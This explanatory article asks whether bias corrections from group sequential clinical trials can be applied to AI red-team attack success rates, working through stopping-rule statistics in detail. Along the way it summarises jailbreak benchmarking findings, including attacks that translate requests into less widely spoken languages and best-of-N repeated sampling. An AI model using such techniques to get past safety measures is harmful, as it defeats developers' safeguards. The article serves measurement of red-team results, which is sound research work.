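# Can conditional bias corrections from group sequential trials be applied to red-team success rates?

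## What do a group sequential trial and a red-team success rate each measure?

Red-teaming an AI system means deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses before someone exploits them, usually with prompts meant to draw out behaviour its developer has tried to prevent. Red-teams often publish the share of attacks that succeeded alongside their findings. This success rate can be biased when early results determine how long testing lasts. The same problem occurs in clinical trials that may stop early, where the measured treatment effect tends to be off in a predictable direction, and medical statisticians have estimators that correct for it. Whether those estimators would work on a red-team's success rate depends on how similar that rate is to a measured treatment effect.

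Suppose a red team tries 20 attacks on a system and one works. If none had worked, the team would have moved on. Since one did, it tries 80 more, gets one further success, and reports 2 successes in 100, or 2%. The success rate was 5% in the first batch and 1.25% in the second, and the team ran the second batch only because the first had a success, so 2% may not be the right estimate. This team has an expansion rule, which is a rule, written or not, under which early results determine whether a red team tests further.

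### Trials that may stop early

An ordinary clinical trial recruits a planned number of patients and analyses the results once, at the end. A group sequential trial analyses them at several planned points, and may stop at any of them under a rule that its statisticians wrote beforehand. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), the US drug regulator's draft of an international guideline, gives an ethical reason for stopping on convincing evidence, which is that fewer patients receive the worse treatment. *Point estimation following a two-stage group sequential trial* (Grayling and Wason, 2022) cites a review in which the most common design had two stages, with 28 of 63 trials.

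The rule usually depends on a test statistic, which is the difference between the two groups of patients divided by its standard error. If the treatment does nothing, chance alone puts this statistic above 2 or below −2 about one time in twenty. The stopping boundary is the value the statistic must cross at a planned analysis for the trial to stop.

That boundary has to be stricter than the usual 5% standard, because every look at the data is another chance to mistake luck for an effect. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how fast the risk of a false positive grows with repeated looks when the treatments are equally good, and what threshold at each look would bring the overall risk back to 5%.

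| Planned looks | Chance of a false positive, testing at 5% each time | Threshold per look that restores 5% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0294 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.0221 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0106 |

This was a practical worry. Pocock had surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 included looks at interim results. Of the 38 investigators who answered the question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

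*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) presents a simulated trial in which both arms had the same 30% chance of success. With 143 patients per arm, one arm had 45 successes and the other 29, a gap of 11 percentage points that was significant by the ordinary test (p = 0.042). By the end of the trial, the arms still differed by 16 successes, but the gap had shrunk to 4.5 points and was no longer significant. Stopping at 143 patients per arm would therefore have produced a false positive.

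Two boundaries are standard. Pocock's sets the same p-value threshold at every look, about 0.016 for five looks. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary is very strict early and relaxes as data accumulate, reaching about 0.04 at the last of five looks. On the scale of the test statistic, its threshold at look $k$ of $K$ is a constant times $\sqrt{K/k}$.

*Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (Robertson, Choodari‐Oskooei and colleagues, 2023) uses as its worked example a trial of a cannabis extract for muscle stiffness in multiple sclerosis. The trial had two looks and an O'Brien-Fleming boundary. The test statistic had to reach 2.797 halfway or 1.977 at the end. It was 2.540 halfway, so the trial continued, and 2.718 at the end. A Brazilian trial of clot removal after stroke had planned for 690 patients, but Ciolino and colleagues report that it stopped enrolling after the first 174 had completed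 follow-up, with a p-value of 0.004 against a boundary of 0.0125.

The choice of boundary alone can determine whether a trial stops early. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalyzes a multiple myeloma trial and finds that O'Brien-Fleming-type limits would have let it continue at its second interim look, while Pocock-type limits would have stopped it for futility. So the number of patients in the final analysis depends on both the data and the stopping rule.

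### Estimand, estimate and bias

All this machinery protects a yes-or-no decision. The size of the effect is a separate matter, and it needs some vocabulary.

The estimand is the quantity that a reported number is meant to estimate. For the cannabis trial, it is the difference the extract makes to a patient's chance of relief. The estimate is calculated from the data. In the trial, 42 of 143 patients on the extract reported relief, compared with 21 of 134 on placebo, which gives an estimated difference of 13.7 percentage points. This is a naive estimate because it treats the sample size as if it were fixed in advance. The red team's success rate of 2 in 100 is naive in the same sense.

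An estimate can differ from its estimand because of random error or bias. Suppose that a system's true success rate is 2% per attempt, and that every red team makes exactly 100 independent attempts, whatever the results. About one team in eight will see no successes, and about one in twenty will see five or more. Most teams will report a rate other than 2%, but over many teams the reports will average 2%. This scatter is random error, and more attempts reduce it. Bias is the expected value of the estimate minus the true value, and averaging over more teams does not remove it.

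When testing can end at different stages, there are two averages to take. Conditional bias is the average error among only those runs that stopped, or went on, at the same point. Marginal bias is the average error over all the runs that the design could have produced. Grayling and Wason write the second as a weighted sum of the first:

$$\text{marginal bias} = \sum_k \Pr(\text{testing ends at stage } k) \times (\text{conditional bias at stage } k)$$

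For the red team above, the conditional question covers only teams that had a success in their first 20 attempts and so continued to 100. The marginal question also includes teams that had no successes, stopped at 20 and reported zero. The two answers can differ substantially. In trials, estimates tend to be too high when the trial stops early for benefit and too low when it continues.

### What a red-team counts

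An attempt is one attack tried once against one system and judged a success or a failure. The judge can be a person, a list of refusal phrases to search for, or another language model with scoring instructions, and the choice can greatly change the measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attack methods against three models on 50 harmful requests. One method, which put the requests into less widely spoken languages, succeeded on 96.0% of the request-model pairs when success meant the absence of refusal phrases, but on only 2.7% when a language model scored the answers for whether they were specific and convincing. For one of the three models, the team read the final responses and found that 31 of the 50 merely translated the request back into English, which the phrase list could not distinguish from compliance.

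Even a good judge distorts a low success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected reported rate as the true success rate times the judge's hit rate, plus the true failure rate times the judge's false-alarm rate. To take invented but plausible figures, if the true success rate is 2%, and the judge recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly passes 1% of failures, the reported rate will average 2.8%. This bias doesn't depend on when the team stopped testing, so no correction borrowed from group sequential trials would reduce it.

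"Attack success rate" can refer to two kinds of rate, which have different denominators. A per-attempt rate divides successes by attempts. A within-k rate is the share of target behaviours (the particular things the red-team wants the system to do) on which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that most published attack success rates are shares of target behaviours, not of attempts. A within-k rate also does not measure effort. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the standard definition counts a success the same whether it took a single query or the entire budget.

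If every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success, and the attempts are independent, the two are tied together:

$$\text{within-}k\text{ rate} = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The term $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that all $k$ attempts fail. If $p$ is 2%, the within-20 rate is 33% and the within-100 rate is 87%. So "2%" and "87%" can describe the same system under the same attack, and a reader can't interpret either figure without knowing which kind of rate it is.

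The formula depends heavily on its assumption, though. Suppose one behaviour in five gives way on 10% of attempts and the other four never give way. The per-attempt rate is still 2% on average, but the within-100 rate is now 20%, because more attempts don't help with the other four. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each request its own success chance, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). The share of requests still unbroken after $N$ attempts then falls roughly as a power of $N$, much more slowly than the exponential decline in the simple formula.

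Chouldechova and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts from two Llama 2 chat models, under each of 49 settings for how randomly the model picks its words. The one-response rate stayed near 20% across nearly all the settings, but the within-49 rate climbed as the settings became more random. It climbed because more prompts had moved from a practically zero chance of success to a small one, and many prompts with a small chance succeed at least once in 49 tries.

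### A success rate needs a threat model

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a red-team success rate has no estimand until somebody supplies a threat model. The threat model must include success criteria, which define what counts as undesirable behaviour and which the judge only approximates. It must also include a distribution of goals, from which the tested requests are a sample, and the resources, information and constraints under which the attacker works. Given a threat model and a rule for combining attempts into a result for each goal, an attack has a definite probability of success, which the reported rate estimates.

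They reach this conclusion through an example from clinical trials. Suppose 65% of patients in a trial survive three years on a new treatment, against 40% on standard care. These figures accurately describe the patients in the trial, but they are only evidence for the claim that the treatment is better in a wider population. If the researchers had instead compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old, the comparison would be invalid however large the sample, because the two numbers estimate different things.

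Red-teaming papers do compare attacks that were given different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize one such comparison, in which Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack method and 31% for a rival. Their method got 392 responses per prompt and needed only one to succeed, while the rival got a single response. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per response would yield at least one success in 392 tries 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent requests to a Llama 2 model without any attack, repeating each one unaltered 50 times at a very random setting, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published attack methods had scored 88% on that model, though under a different judge.

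Their argument is about comparing rates, and they exempt red-teaming that only sets out to show that a failure is possible. But it applies just as well to a single rate like 2 in 100. To interpret that rate, a reader needs to know whether the 100 attempts were at one target behaviour or at a hundred, and whether the 80 later attempts came from the same source as the first 20. In a trial, the corresponding details are set out in the protocol before the first patient enrols. In its draft, FDA asks for advance specification of the number and timing of interim analyses, the anticipated rule, and an analysis matched to each estimand. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to reporting randomised trials, has an item for interim analyses and stopping guidelines. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers on red-teaming often define the success rate ambiguously and omit the code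 for computing it. They add that such gaps are often impossible to repair afterwards unless the team logged its data in fine detail.

Whether a bias correction from trials can apply also depends on the choice between a per-attempt and a within-k rate. A stopping rule changes when a trial ends but not what it estimates. For example, disability 90 days after a stroke is the same quantity after 174 patients as after 690. Similarly, going from 20 attempts to 100 gives more data on the same per-attempt rate $p$, provided the extra attempts are of the same kind as the early ones, and one can sensibly ask how far the expansion rule has biased the estimate. But a within-k rate becomes a different quantity if $k$ grows with the testing. A team that makes 20 attempts at each behaviour and then, encouraged by the results, goes on to 100 has replaced a within-20 rate with a within-100 rate. At a constant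 2% success rate per attempt, the true value rises from 33% to 87%, and an estimator should not remove that difference because it is not an error.

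## Why is an estimate taken at a stopping boundary wrong on average?

A trial stops early for benefit when its results so far look good, usually partly because the treatment works and partly because the early patients happened to do well. Since good luck helps a trial reach the boundary, trials that stop have had more of it than average, and trials that continue have had less. The naive estimate includes this luck, so in trials that stop early it overstates the benefit on average.

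Suppose a treatment improves an outcome by 0.30 standard deviations. Researchers compare it with placebo in two equal groups, analyze the data after 200 patients and again after 400, and stop the trial at the first analysis if the test statistic reaches 2.797, the boundary from the cannabis trial. After 200 patients, the standard error of the estimated effect is about 0.141, so the statistic reaches 2.797 only if the estimate is at least 0.396. Every such trial that stops early therefore overestimates the effect by at least about a third.

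The trials that continue include all those with poor early results and all those whose early results were about right. Only the quarter with the highest early estimates is missing, which lowers the average estimate at the first look from 0.30 to 0.24. The next 200 patients show an average effect of 0.30, because their results don't depend on how the first 200 did. Pooling the two halves gives an average of 0.27, which is still too low.

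### The three formulas

A trial's information measures the precision of its estimate and equals one divided by the squared standard error. In the example, it is $I_1 = 50$ at the first look and $I_2 = 100$ at the second. The true effect is $\theta$, and the boundary at the first look is $e$. In Grayling and Wason's model, the first test statistic $Z_1$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\theta\sqrt{I_1}$ and standard deviation 1, and the estimate at that look is $Z_1/\sqrt{I_1}$.

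The luck in the first stage is the gap between $Z_1$ and its mean. The trial stops if this luck is at least

$$a = e-\theta\sqrt{I_1}$$

In the example, $a$ is 2.797 − 2.121 = 0.676, so the trial stops only if its result is at least about two-thirds of a standard error better than expected.

The bias depends on $a$ through two standard functions. The first, $\varphi(a)$, is the height at $a$ of the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The second, $\Phi(a)$, is the chance that a random draw from that distribution falls below $a$, so the trial continues with probability $\Phi(a)$ and stops with probability $1-\Phi(a)$.

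For the trials that stop, we need the average of all draws above $a$. This is the integral of $x\varphi(x)$ from $a$ upwards, divided by the chance of landing there. The integral is simply $\varphi(a)$, because the slope of the bell curve at $x$ is $-x\varphi(x)$. Dividing by $\sqrt{I_1}$ converts the result from the scale of the test statistic to the scale of the effect:

$$\text{bias if stopped}=\frac{\varphi(a)}{\sqrt{I_1}\,(1-\Phi(a))}$$

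Luck averages zero over all trials, so the trials that continue must have average luck of $-\varphi(a)/\Phi(a)$. Their final estimate gives the first stage a weight of $I_1/I_2$ and the new data the rest. The new data are unbiased, so only the first part contributes an error:

$$\text{bias if continued}=-\frac{\sqrt{I_1}}{I_2}\cdot\frac{\varphi(a)}{\Phi(a)}$$

In the weighted sum that gives the marginal bias, the probabilities cancel the denominators, which leaves

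$$\text{overall bias}=\frac{(I_2-I_1)\,\varphi(a)}{I_2\sqrt{I_1}}$$

*Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (Kristensen and Parner, 2025) gives all three formulas for a trial with two equal stages. Robertson and colleagues give the last two for stages of any size.

In the example, $\varphi(0.676)$ is 0.318 and $\Phi(0.676)$ is 0.750. A quarter of trials stop, with a bias of 0.318 / (7.07 × 0.250) = +0.180, so their average estimate is 0.48. The other three-quarters continue, with a bias of −0.0707 × 0.318 / 0.750 = −0.030, so their average estimate is 0.27. The average bias over all trials is 0.25 × 0.180 − 0.75 × 0.030, or about +0.02, which matches the third formula.

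The same design behaves differently for other true effects:

| True effect | Chance of stopping | Average estimate if stopped | Average estimate if continued | Average over all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 8% | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 0.30 | 25% | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 0.40 | 51% | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 77% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

The true effect grows fivefold from the top row to the bottom, but the average estimate from a stopped trial (third column) rises by only about a quarter. A trial stops at the boundary only if its estimate is at least 0.396, and most stopped trials have estimates not far above that, so the estimate depends nearly as much on the trial's design as on the treatment.

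Stopped trials usually have the larger bias, though not always. In the bottom row, estimates from continued trials are too low by 0.09 on average, while those from stopped trials are too high by 0.06. Kristensen and Parner show that with two equal stages, continued trials have the larger bias when the chance of continuing is below one in three. If a treatment works so well that most trials stop, a trial that continues must have had rather poor early results by chance.

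The overall bias is largest when the true effect equals the floor. There $a$ is zero and $\varphi(a)$ peaks at 0.399, so the overall bias in this design is 0.028. The boundary $e$ enters the third formula only through $a$, so moving the boundary changes which true effect has the largest overall bias but not how large that bias is. Walter, Guyatt and colleagues (2019) likewise found, in *Randomised trials with provision for early stopping for benefit (or harm)*, that the maximum overall bias is the same for all stopping rules and is usually less than 10% of the true benefit. In the main example it is about 7%.

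Robertson and colleagues checked this pattern by simulating the cannabis trial 100,000 times for each of several assumed effects. The trial had recruited fewer patients than planned, so the first look already had about 80% of the final information. The trial could stop then only if the extract raised the share of patients with relief by at least 15.8 percentage points. With a true difference of 14 points, 37% of simulated trials stopped, and their estimates averaged 19.7 points, while the rest averaged 11.3. The average over all the simulated trials was 14.4 points, close to the true difference, because the overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out.

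### Why the two errors don't cancel

The estimate is biased on average, even though luck averages out to zero over all trials, because lucky and unlucky starts affect the estimate differently. A lucky start ends the trial and goes straight into the published estimate, whereas an unlucky one leads to more data, which dilute it.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, put this into one equation:

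$$\text{overall bias}=-\frac{\text{Cov}(\text{estimate},\,\text{sample size})}{\text{average sample size}}$$

The covariance is negative when high estimates tend to come with small samples, as they do when trials stop for benefit. The minus sign then makes the bias positive. If the sample size is fixed, the covariance is zero and so is the bias.

The errors cancel if each trial is weighted by its size. In the example, a quarter of trials have 200 patients and average 0.48, and three-quarters have 400 patients and average 0.27. Weighted by patients, the average is exactly 0.30. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends the same weighting in meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, to reduce the overall bias. Leaving out the stopped trials because their estimates are too high makes the combined estimate worse. Schou and Marschner (2011), in *Biases in clinical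 trials with sequential monitoring*, found that the remaining trials underestimate the effect, and that the most biased of them are overweighted the most. When they included all the trials, the combined estimate was unbiased.

None of this depends on the bell curve. Shin and colleagues recount a theorem that Starr and Woodroofe proved in 1968: if sampling ends when the running average first exceeds an upper boundary set in advance, the final average is too high in expectation, whatever the boundary. (The theorem requires that the average is certain to cross eventually.) They also work out an extreme case with yes-or-no data, in which sampling ends at the first success. If the chance of success is $p$, the average reported rate is

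$$\frac{p\,\ln(1/p)}{1-p}$$

where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. Suppose many red-teams attack a system that gives way on 2% of attempts, and each team stops at its first success and reports one success over the number of attempts it took. Their reports will average 8%, four times the truth. A few teams succeed on the first attempt and report 100%, and nobody can report less than zero to balance them. Yet all the teams' successes divided by all their attempts would come very close to 2%.

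Pooling needs many runs, but someone who reads about a single trial has only one, and also knows at which look it ended. *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas, 2020) gives the example of a company that tests several prototypes of an online service, keeps those whose average revenue crosses a boundary, and drops the rest. The measured revenue of the dropped prototypes is too low on average, because the company dropped them partly due to bad luck. If the company knew only that the marginal (overall) bias is upward, it might wrongly conclude that these prototypes are even worse than they looked.

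### Why small trials produce the largest errors

Walter and colleagues calculated how these biases depend on the size of a trial. Robertson and colleagues present the results for trials of 620, 100 and 40 patients, which have an 80% chance of detecting true effects of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations respectively. The results cover true effects from −0.5 to 1 standard deviation. Each trial has one interim look, halfway through, and stops there if the p-value is below 0.0088, a one-sided O'Brien-Fleming boundary.

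Among trials that stop early, the overestimate grows as the trial shrinks. The formulas show how quickly. With a true effect of 0.2 in all three trials, and patients split equally between two groups, they give:

| Patients | Lowest estimate that stops the trial | Chance of stopping | Average estimate if stopped | Average estimate if continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | 0.27 | 27% | 0.34 | 0.17 |
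| 100 | 0.67 | 5% | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 1.06 | 3% | 1.23 | 0.19 |

A small trial has a large standard error, so its estimate has to be very high to cross the stopping boundary. A 40-patient trial of this treatment can stop only if its estimate is more than five times the true effect, and the estimates from trials that do stop average about six times the true effect.

Trials that continue are biased in the opposite direction, and the bias grows with the size of the trial. At this true effect, a 40-patient trial nearly always continues, so continuing is hardly any evidence that its results were too low. A 620-patient trial has a fair chance of stopping, so one that continues has probably underestimated the effect a little.

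The extreme overestimates arise when a trial is too small for the effect it is measuring, because it can then cross the boundary only by chance. The less likely a trial was to stop, the more chance must have inflated its estimate if it did. A small sample is not a problem in itself. A 40-patient trial of a treatment with a true effect of 0.8 stops 28% of the time and then overestimates the effect by roughly 70%, much like the 620-patient trial in the table.

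Robertson and colleagues argue that the large biases should be read with this rarity in mind, which seems right for someone choosing a design. An error that occurs in 3% of trials adds little to the overall bias, which is at most 0.09 for the 40-patient trial and 0.02 for the 620-patient trial, whatever the true effect. Berckmoes, Ivanova and Molenberghs (2017) prove in *On the sample mean after a group sequential trial* that, for a fixed number of looks, the overall bias shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the first-stage sample size, so they advise starting with a large enough first group. But rarity is little help to someone reading the results of a trial that did stop. Walter and colleagues are most concerned about that case, especially when stopping was unlikely.

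### What the formulas assume

The derivation relies on three features of a well-run trial. The first is that the true effect $\theta$ is fixed, so both groups of patients help to estimate the same number. If the treatment changed between the stages, say because the doctors adjusted the dose after the first look, the pooled estimate would mix two effects, and there would be no single $\theta$ to measure its error against.

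Observations must also be independent, which keeps the second-stage data unbiased whatever happened in the first stage. If something pushed both stages in the same direction, such as an unusually healthy group of volunteers, the new patients' results would share part of the first stage's chance error and dilute it less. The standard error would probably also be too small, making every figure calculated from $I_1$ wrong.

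Finally, calculating the bias requires knowing the boundary. Suppose the trial with a true effect of 0.30 had used Pocock's boundary for two looks, which is about 2.18, instead of 2.797. It would have stopped 48% of the time instead of 25%. The bias would have been +0.12 instead of +0.18 after stopping, and −0.05 instead of −0.03 after continuing. A trial that continued could have produced the same data under either boundary, so nobody can tell from the data alone which bias applies. The results of Berckmoes and colleagues also cover rules without a sharp boundary, where a good interim result only makes stopping more likely, provided that the probability of stopping at each possible result is fixed beforehand.

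The normal distribution matters less. Grayling and Wason note that it holds at least approximately for a very wide range of trials. It would describe 20 attempts with a 2% success rate poorly, but in that case one can add up the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 or more successes directly.

The direction of the bias depends on the stopping rule. It reverses under a futility rule, which stops trials with disappointing results. Walter, Han and colleagues, in *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early*, describe underestimates in the trials that stop and some overestimation in those that continue. If a red team continues testing only after an early success, the runs that continue will likewise tend to overestimate the success rate, because they all began with a success.

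## How is conditional bias corrected, and at what cost?

The bias formulas all contain the true effect $\theta$, which is unknown, so a correction can use only the data and the stopping rule.

The cannabis trial is a good worked example because Robertson and colleagues calculated all the main corrections for it. At the first look, 27 of 101 patients on the extract and 12 of 97 on placebo had reported relief, a difference of 0.144. Among the later patients, the counts were 15 of 42 and 9 of 37, a difference of 0.114. Pooling all the patients gives the naive estimate of 0.137. The statistical information was about 313 at the first look and 394 at the end.

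In the real trial, the investigators cut the planned size from 400 patients to 300 after the first look. Robertson and colleagues ignore this change because allowing for it would have ruled out most of the corrections they wanted to show. It would have left only a median-unbiased estimate, which is as likely to be too high as too low.

### Subtracting the bias

Whitehead proposed the most direct correction in 1986, which is to estimate the overall bias and subtract it. Since the bias depends on the true effect, he evaluated it at the corrected value:

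$$\tilde\theta=\hat\theta-\text{overall bias at }\tilde\theta$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the naive estimate and $\tilde\theta$ is the corrected one. Because $\tilde\theta$ appears on both sides, the equation has to be solved numerically. If the true effect were $\tilde\theta$, the average naive estimate over all possible trials would equal the value actually observed.

In the cannabis trial, if the true difference were 0.137, the overall bias would be 0.0043, and subtracting that from the estimate of 0.137 gives 0.1327. If the true difference were 0.1327, the bias would be 0.0042, which gives 0.1328, and further steps change nothing. The marginal correction therefore lowers the estimate from 0.137 to 0.133. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* (Robertson, Choodari‐Oskooei and colleagues, 2022) reports that Guo and Liu proposed stopping after a single step, which makes no practical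 difference here.

### Conditioning on the stage

Troendle and Yu (1999) kept Whitehead's equation but replaced the overall bias with the conditional bias, which is the bias among trials that ended at the same stage. For the cannabis trial, this is the bias among trials that continued. That bias is negative, so subtracting it raises the estimate.

This search takes more steps. If the true difference were 0.137, about 65% of trials would continue, and their estimates would be too low by 0.026 on average, which suggests a corrected value of 0.163. But if the true difference were 0.163, only 47% of trials would continue, and those trials would have had worse luck, so the bias would be 0.038. The next corrected values are 0.175 and 0.182, and the search settles at 0.191. At that value only 28% of trials would continue, so the correction implies that the cannabis trial was rather unlucky.

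The same number comes out of a different argument, based on likelihood. The likelihood of a parameter value is the probability (or probability density) it gives to the observed data, and the naive estimate is the value that maximises it. The conditional maximum likelihood estimate maximises the probability of the data given the stage at which testing ended. For a trial that stopped at the first look, the quantity to maximise is

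$$\frac{\varphi(Z_1-\theta\sqrt{I_1})}{1-\Phi(a)}, \qquad a=e-\theta\sqrt{I_1}$$

The numerator of this fraction is the ordinary likelihood, which peaks at the naive estimate. The denominator is the chance of stopping, which rises with $\theta$, so dividing by it moves the peak towards smaller effects. A trial of a weak treatment rarely crosses the boundary, but when it does, the result is usually just above the boundary.

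To find the peak, take the logarithm and set its slope to zero. The top contributes $\sqrt{I_1}(Z_1-\theta\sqrt{I_1})$ and the bottom contributes $-\sqrt{I_1}\,\varphi(a)/(1-\Phi(a))$. Dividing their sum by $I_1$ and rearranging gives

$$\theta=\hat\theta-\frac{\varphi(a)}{\sqrt{I_1}\,(1-\Phi(a))}$$

The last term is the bias formula for stopped trials, so maximising the conditional likelihood gives the same correction as subtracting the conditional bias, as Fan, DeMets and Lan showed in 2004. For continued trials, the same steps with $\Phi(a)$ in the denominator give the corresponding bias formula.

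In practice, this correction involves finding the observed estimate in a table of average estimates and reading off the true effect that produces it. In the design with information of 50 and 100 and a boundary of 2.797, the average estimate from stopped trials is 0.48 when the true effect is 0.30. A trial that stopped with an estimate of 0.48 therefore gets a corrected estimate of 0.30.

### Averaging the second stage

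A much simpler way to avoid conditional bias is to discard the first-stage data. An estimate from the later patients alone is right on average among trials that continued. In the cannabis trial this estimate is 0.114, but it uses only 79 of the 277 patients.

The Rao-Blackwell theorem gives a way to recover some of the lost precision while keeping the estimate unbiased. The method replaces the unbiased but noisy second-stage estimate with its average over all the data that would have let the trial continue and given the same pooled estimate. This average is still unbiased, and its variance is no larger than that of the second-stage estimate.

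A pooled estimate of 0.137 could have come from many combinations of stage results. The estimates might have been 0.12 in the first stage and 0.20 in the second, or 0.15 and 0.09. But the first-stage estimate can't have been above 0.158, because the trial would then have stopped. Once we know the pooled estimate, the probabilities of these combinations don't depend on the true effect, so we can average over them without knowing the true effect.

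Given the pooled estimate $\hat\theta$, the first-stage estimate follows a bell curve centred on $\hat\theta$, with a standard deviation of

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{I_1}-\frac{1}{I_2}}$$

The stopping rule cuts off the part of this curve above $e/\sqrt{I_1}$. Let $b=(e/\sqrt{I_1}-\hat\theta)/s$ be the distance from the centre to the cut, in standard deviations. The average of what remains is $\hat\theta-s\,\varphi(b)/\Phi(b)$. Since the two stages must still combine to give $\hat\theta$, the second-stage estimate has to average

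$$\hat\theta+\frac{I_1}{I_2-I_1}\,s\,\frac{\varphi(b)}{\Phi(b)}$$

This is the conditionally unbiased estimate. In the cannabis trial $s$ is 0.0256 and $b$ is 0.825, so the first stage averages 0.128 and the second 0.172. (The closed formula printed by Robertson and colleagues has two signs reversed and would give almost exactly zero. With the signs as above, it reproduces the 0.172 they report.)

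### Why the corrections point in different directions

Whitehead's correction lowered the estimate from 0.137 to 0.133, while the conditional corrections raised it to 0.172 or 0.191. The results differ because the corrections average over different sets of trials. On average, the naive estimate is slightly too high across all possible trials but too low among those that continued.

The averages from the previous calculation show the same disagreement. The first stage always takes place, so its estimate is unbiased over all possible trials. Averaging it by the Rao-Blackwell method gives the marginally unbiased estimate, 0.128. Averaging the second-stage estimate the same way gives the conditionally unbiased estimate, 0.172. The naive estimate, 0.137, is the information-weighted average of the two, so if one is below it, the other must be above it.

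When a trial stops early for benefit, both corrections shrink the estimated benefit, but the conditional correction shrinks it much more. A trial in the 50-and-100 design that stops with $Z=3.5$ has a naive estimate of 0.495. Whitehead's correction reduces this to 0.47 and the conditional correction to 0.355. *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features* (Asikanius, Wolbers and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional cancer trial that stopped with about two-thirds of its planned information. Patients on the new drug got worse at 0.61 times the rate of the others, where a ratio of 1 would mean no benefit. The marginal correction changed this ratio to 0.62 and the conditional correction to 0.78.

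For a red-team that goes on only after an early success, the conditional correction would point down.

### The price in precision

Oddly, both conditional estimates for the cannabis trial are higher than the result from either stage. The first stage showed 0.144 and the second 0.114, so the later patients' results don't suggest that the first result was low by chance. The corrections can't account for this because they use only the pooled estimate and the stage at which the trial ended. Robertson and colleagues call the data rather extreme, with the first-stage result close to the boundary and well above the second-stage result.

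Their simulations of this design also covered the corrected estimates. The table gives the results for trials that continued when the true difference was 0.14. I calculated the root mean squared error in the last column from the two columns before it. It combines bias and random scatter into a typical size of error.

| Estimate | Value in the real trial | Average in simulated trials | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
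|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.137 | 0.113 | 0.038 | 0.047 |
| Whitehead's correction | 0.133 | 0.110 | 0.036 | 0.047 |
| Marginally unbiased | 0.128 | 0.106 | 0.030 | 0.045 |
| Conditional maximum likelihood | 0.191 | 0.154 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Conditionally unbiased | 0.172 | 0.140 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| Second stage alone | 0.114 | 0.140 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

The conditionally unbiased estimate removes the conditional bias and is far more precise than an estimate from the second stage alone, but its typical error is 1.5 times that of the naive estimate. This is because the naive estimate, though too low by 0.027 on average, varies much less. The same pattern holds at the other true differences tested, 0.10 and 0.18.

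In this simulation, the conditional maximum likelihood estimate overshoots by 0.014, which is slightly worse than the conditionally unbiased estimate. Subtracting the bias calculated at an estimate doesn't remove the bias exactly, because the estimate is uncertain and the bias doesn't change linearly.

In their earlier review, Robertson and colleagues attribute the loss of precision to lost information. The stage at which a trial ended is evidence about the treatment, since trials of effective treatments stop more often. A conditional estimate takes the stage as given and so discards this evidence.

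Whether the correction is worth the larger typical error depends on how the estimate will be used. Someone who has to act on one trial may prefer the naive estimate. Averaging the naive estimates from a thousand trials, all of which continued, would remove most of the random scatter but leave the bias of −0.027.

### Near the boundary

The conditional correction can be badly wrong for trials that stop early. The next table shows its effect on trials in the 50-and-100 design that stop at the first look, for different values of the test statistic.

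| Test statistic when the trial stops | Naive estimate | Conditional maximum likelihood estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0.566 | 0.517 |
| 3.5 | 0.495 | 0.355 |
| 3.2 | 0.453 | 0.147 |
| 3.1 | 0.438 | 0.009 |
| 3.0 | 0.424 | −0.246 |
| 2.9 | 0.410 | −0.949 |

The trial in the bottom row stopped because the treatment looked good, but the corrected estimate implies serious harm, of nearly one standard deviation. A slightly higher test statistic, 3.2 instead of 2.9, would have changed the naive estimate by 0.04 and the corrected estimate by 1.1.

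This happens because the average estimate from stopped trials hardly depends on the true effect, so a small difference in the estimate implies a huge difference in the true effect. The average also never falls below 0.396, the lowest estimate that stops the trial. For the average to be as low as 0.41, the treatment would have to be so harmful that almost no trial would stop, and the few that did would barely reach the boundary.

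In this design, the corrected estimate is negative whenever the test statistic falls between 2.797 and about 3.095. If the true effect is 0.30, about a third of the trials that stop early fall in that range. Asikanius and colleagues cite work by Marschner and colleagues, which also found that a trial can stop for benefit even though its conditional estimate shows none.

A confidence interval built on the same principle at least shows how uncertain the corrected estimate is. An exact conditional 95% interval for the trial that stopped at 2.9 runs from about −4.7 to 0.56. *Confidence Intervals for Adaptive Trial Designs II* points out that the lower limit keeps falling as the result gets closer to the boundary. When the effect is a difference between two proportions, the limit can fall below −1, the smallest possible difference. The paper discusses restricting the interval's range as one remedy,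 but the restricted interval can be empty.

The Rao-Blackwell correction does not help when a trial stopped at its first look, because there is no second stage to average. Grayling and Wason use the naive estimate in that case. A red team that has expanded its testing is better placed because it has later attempts.

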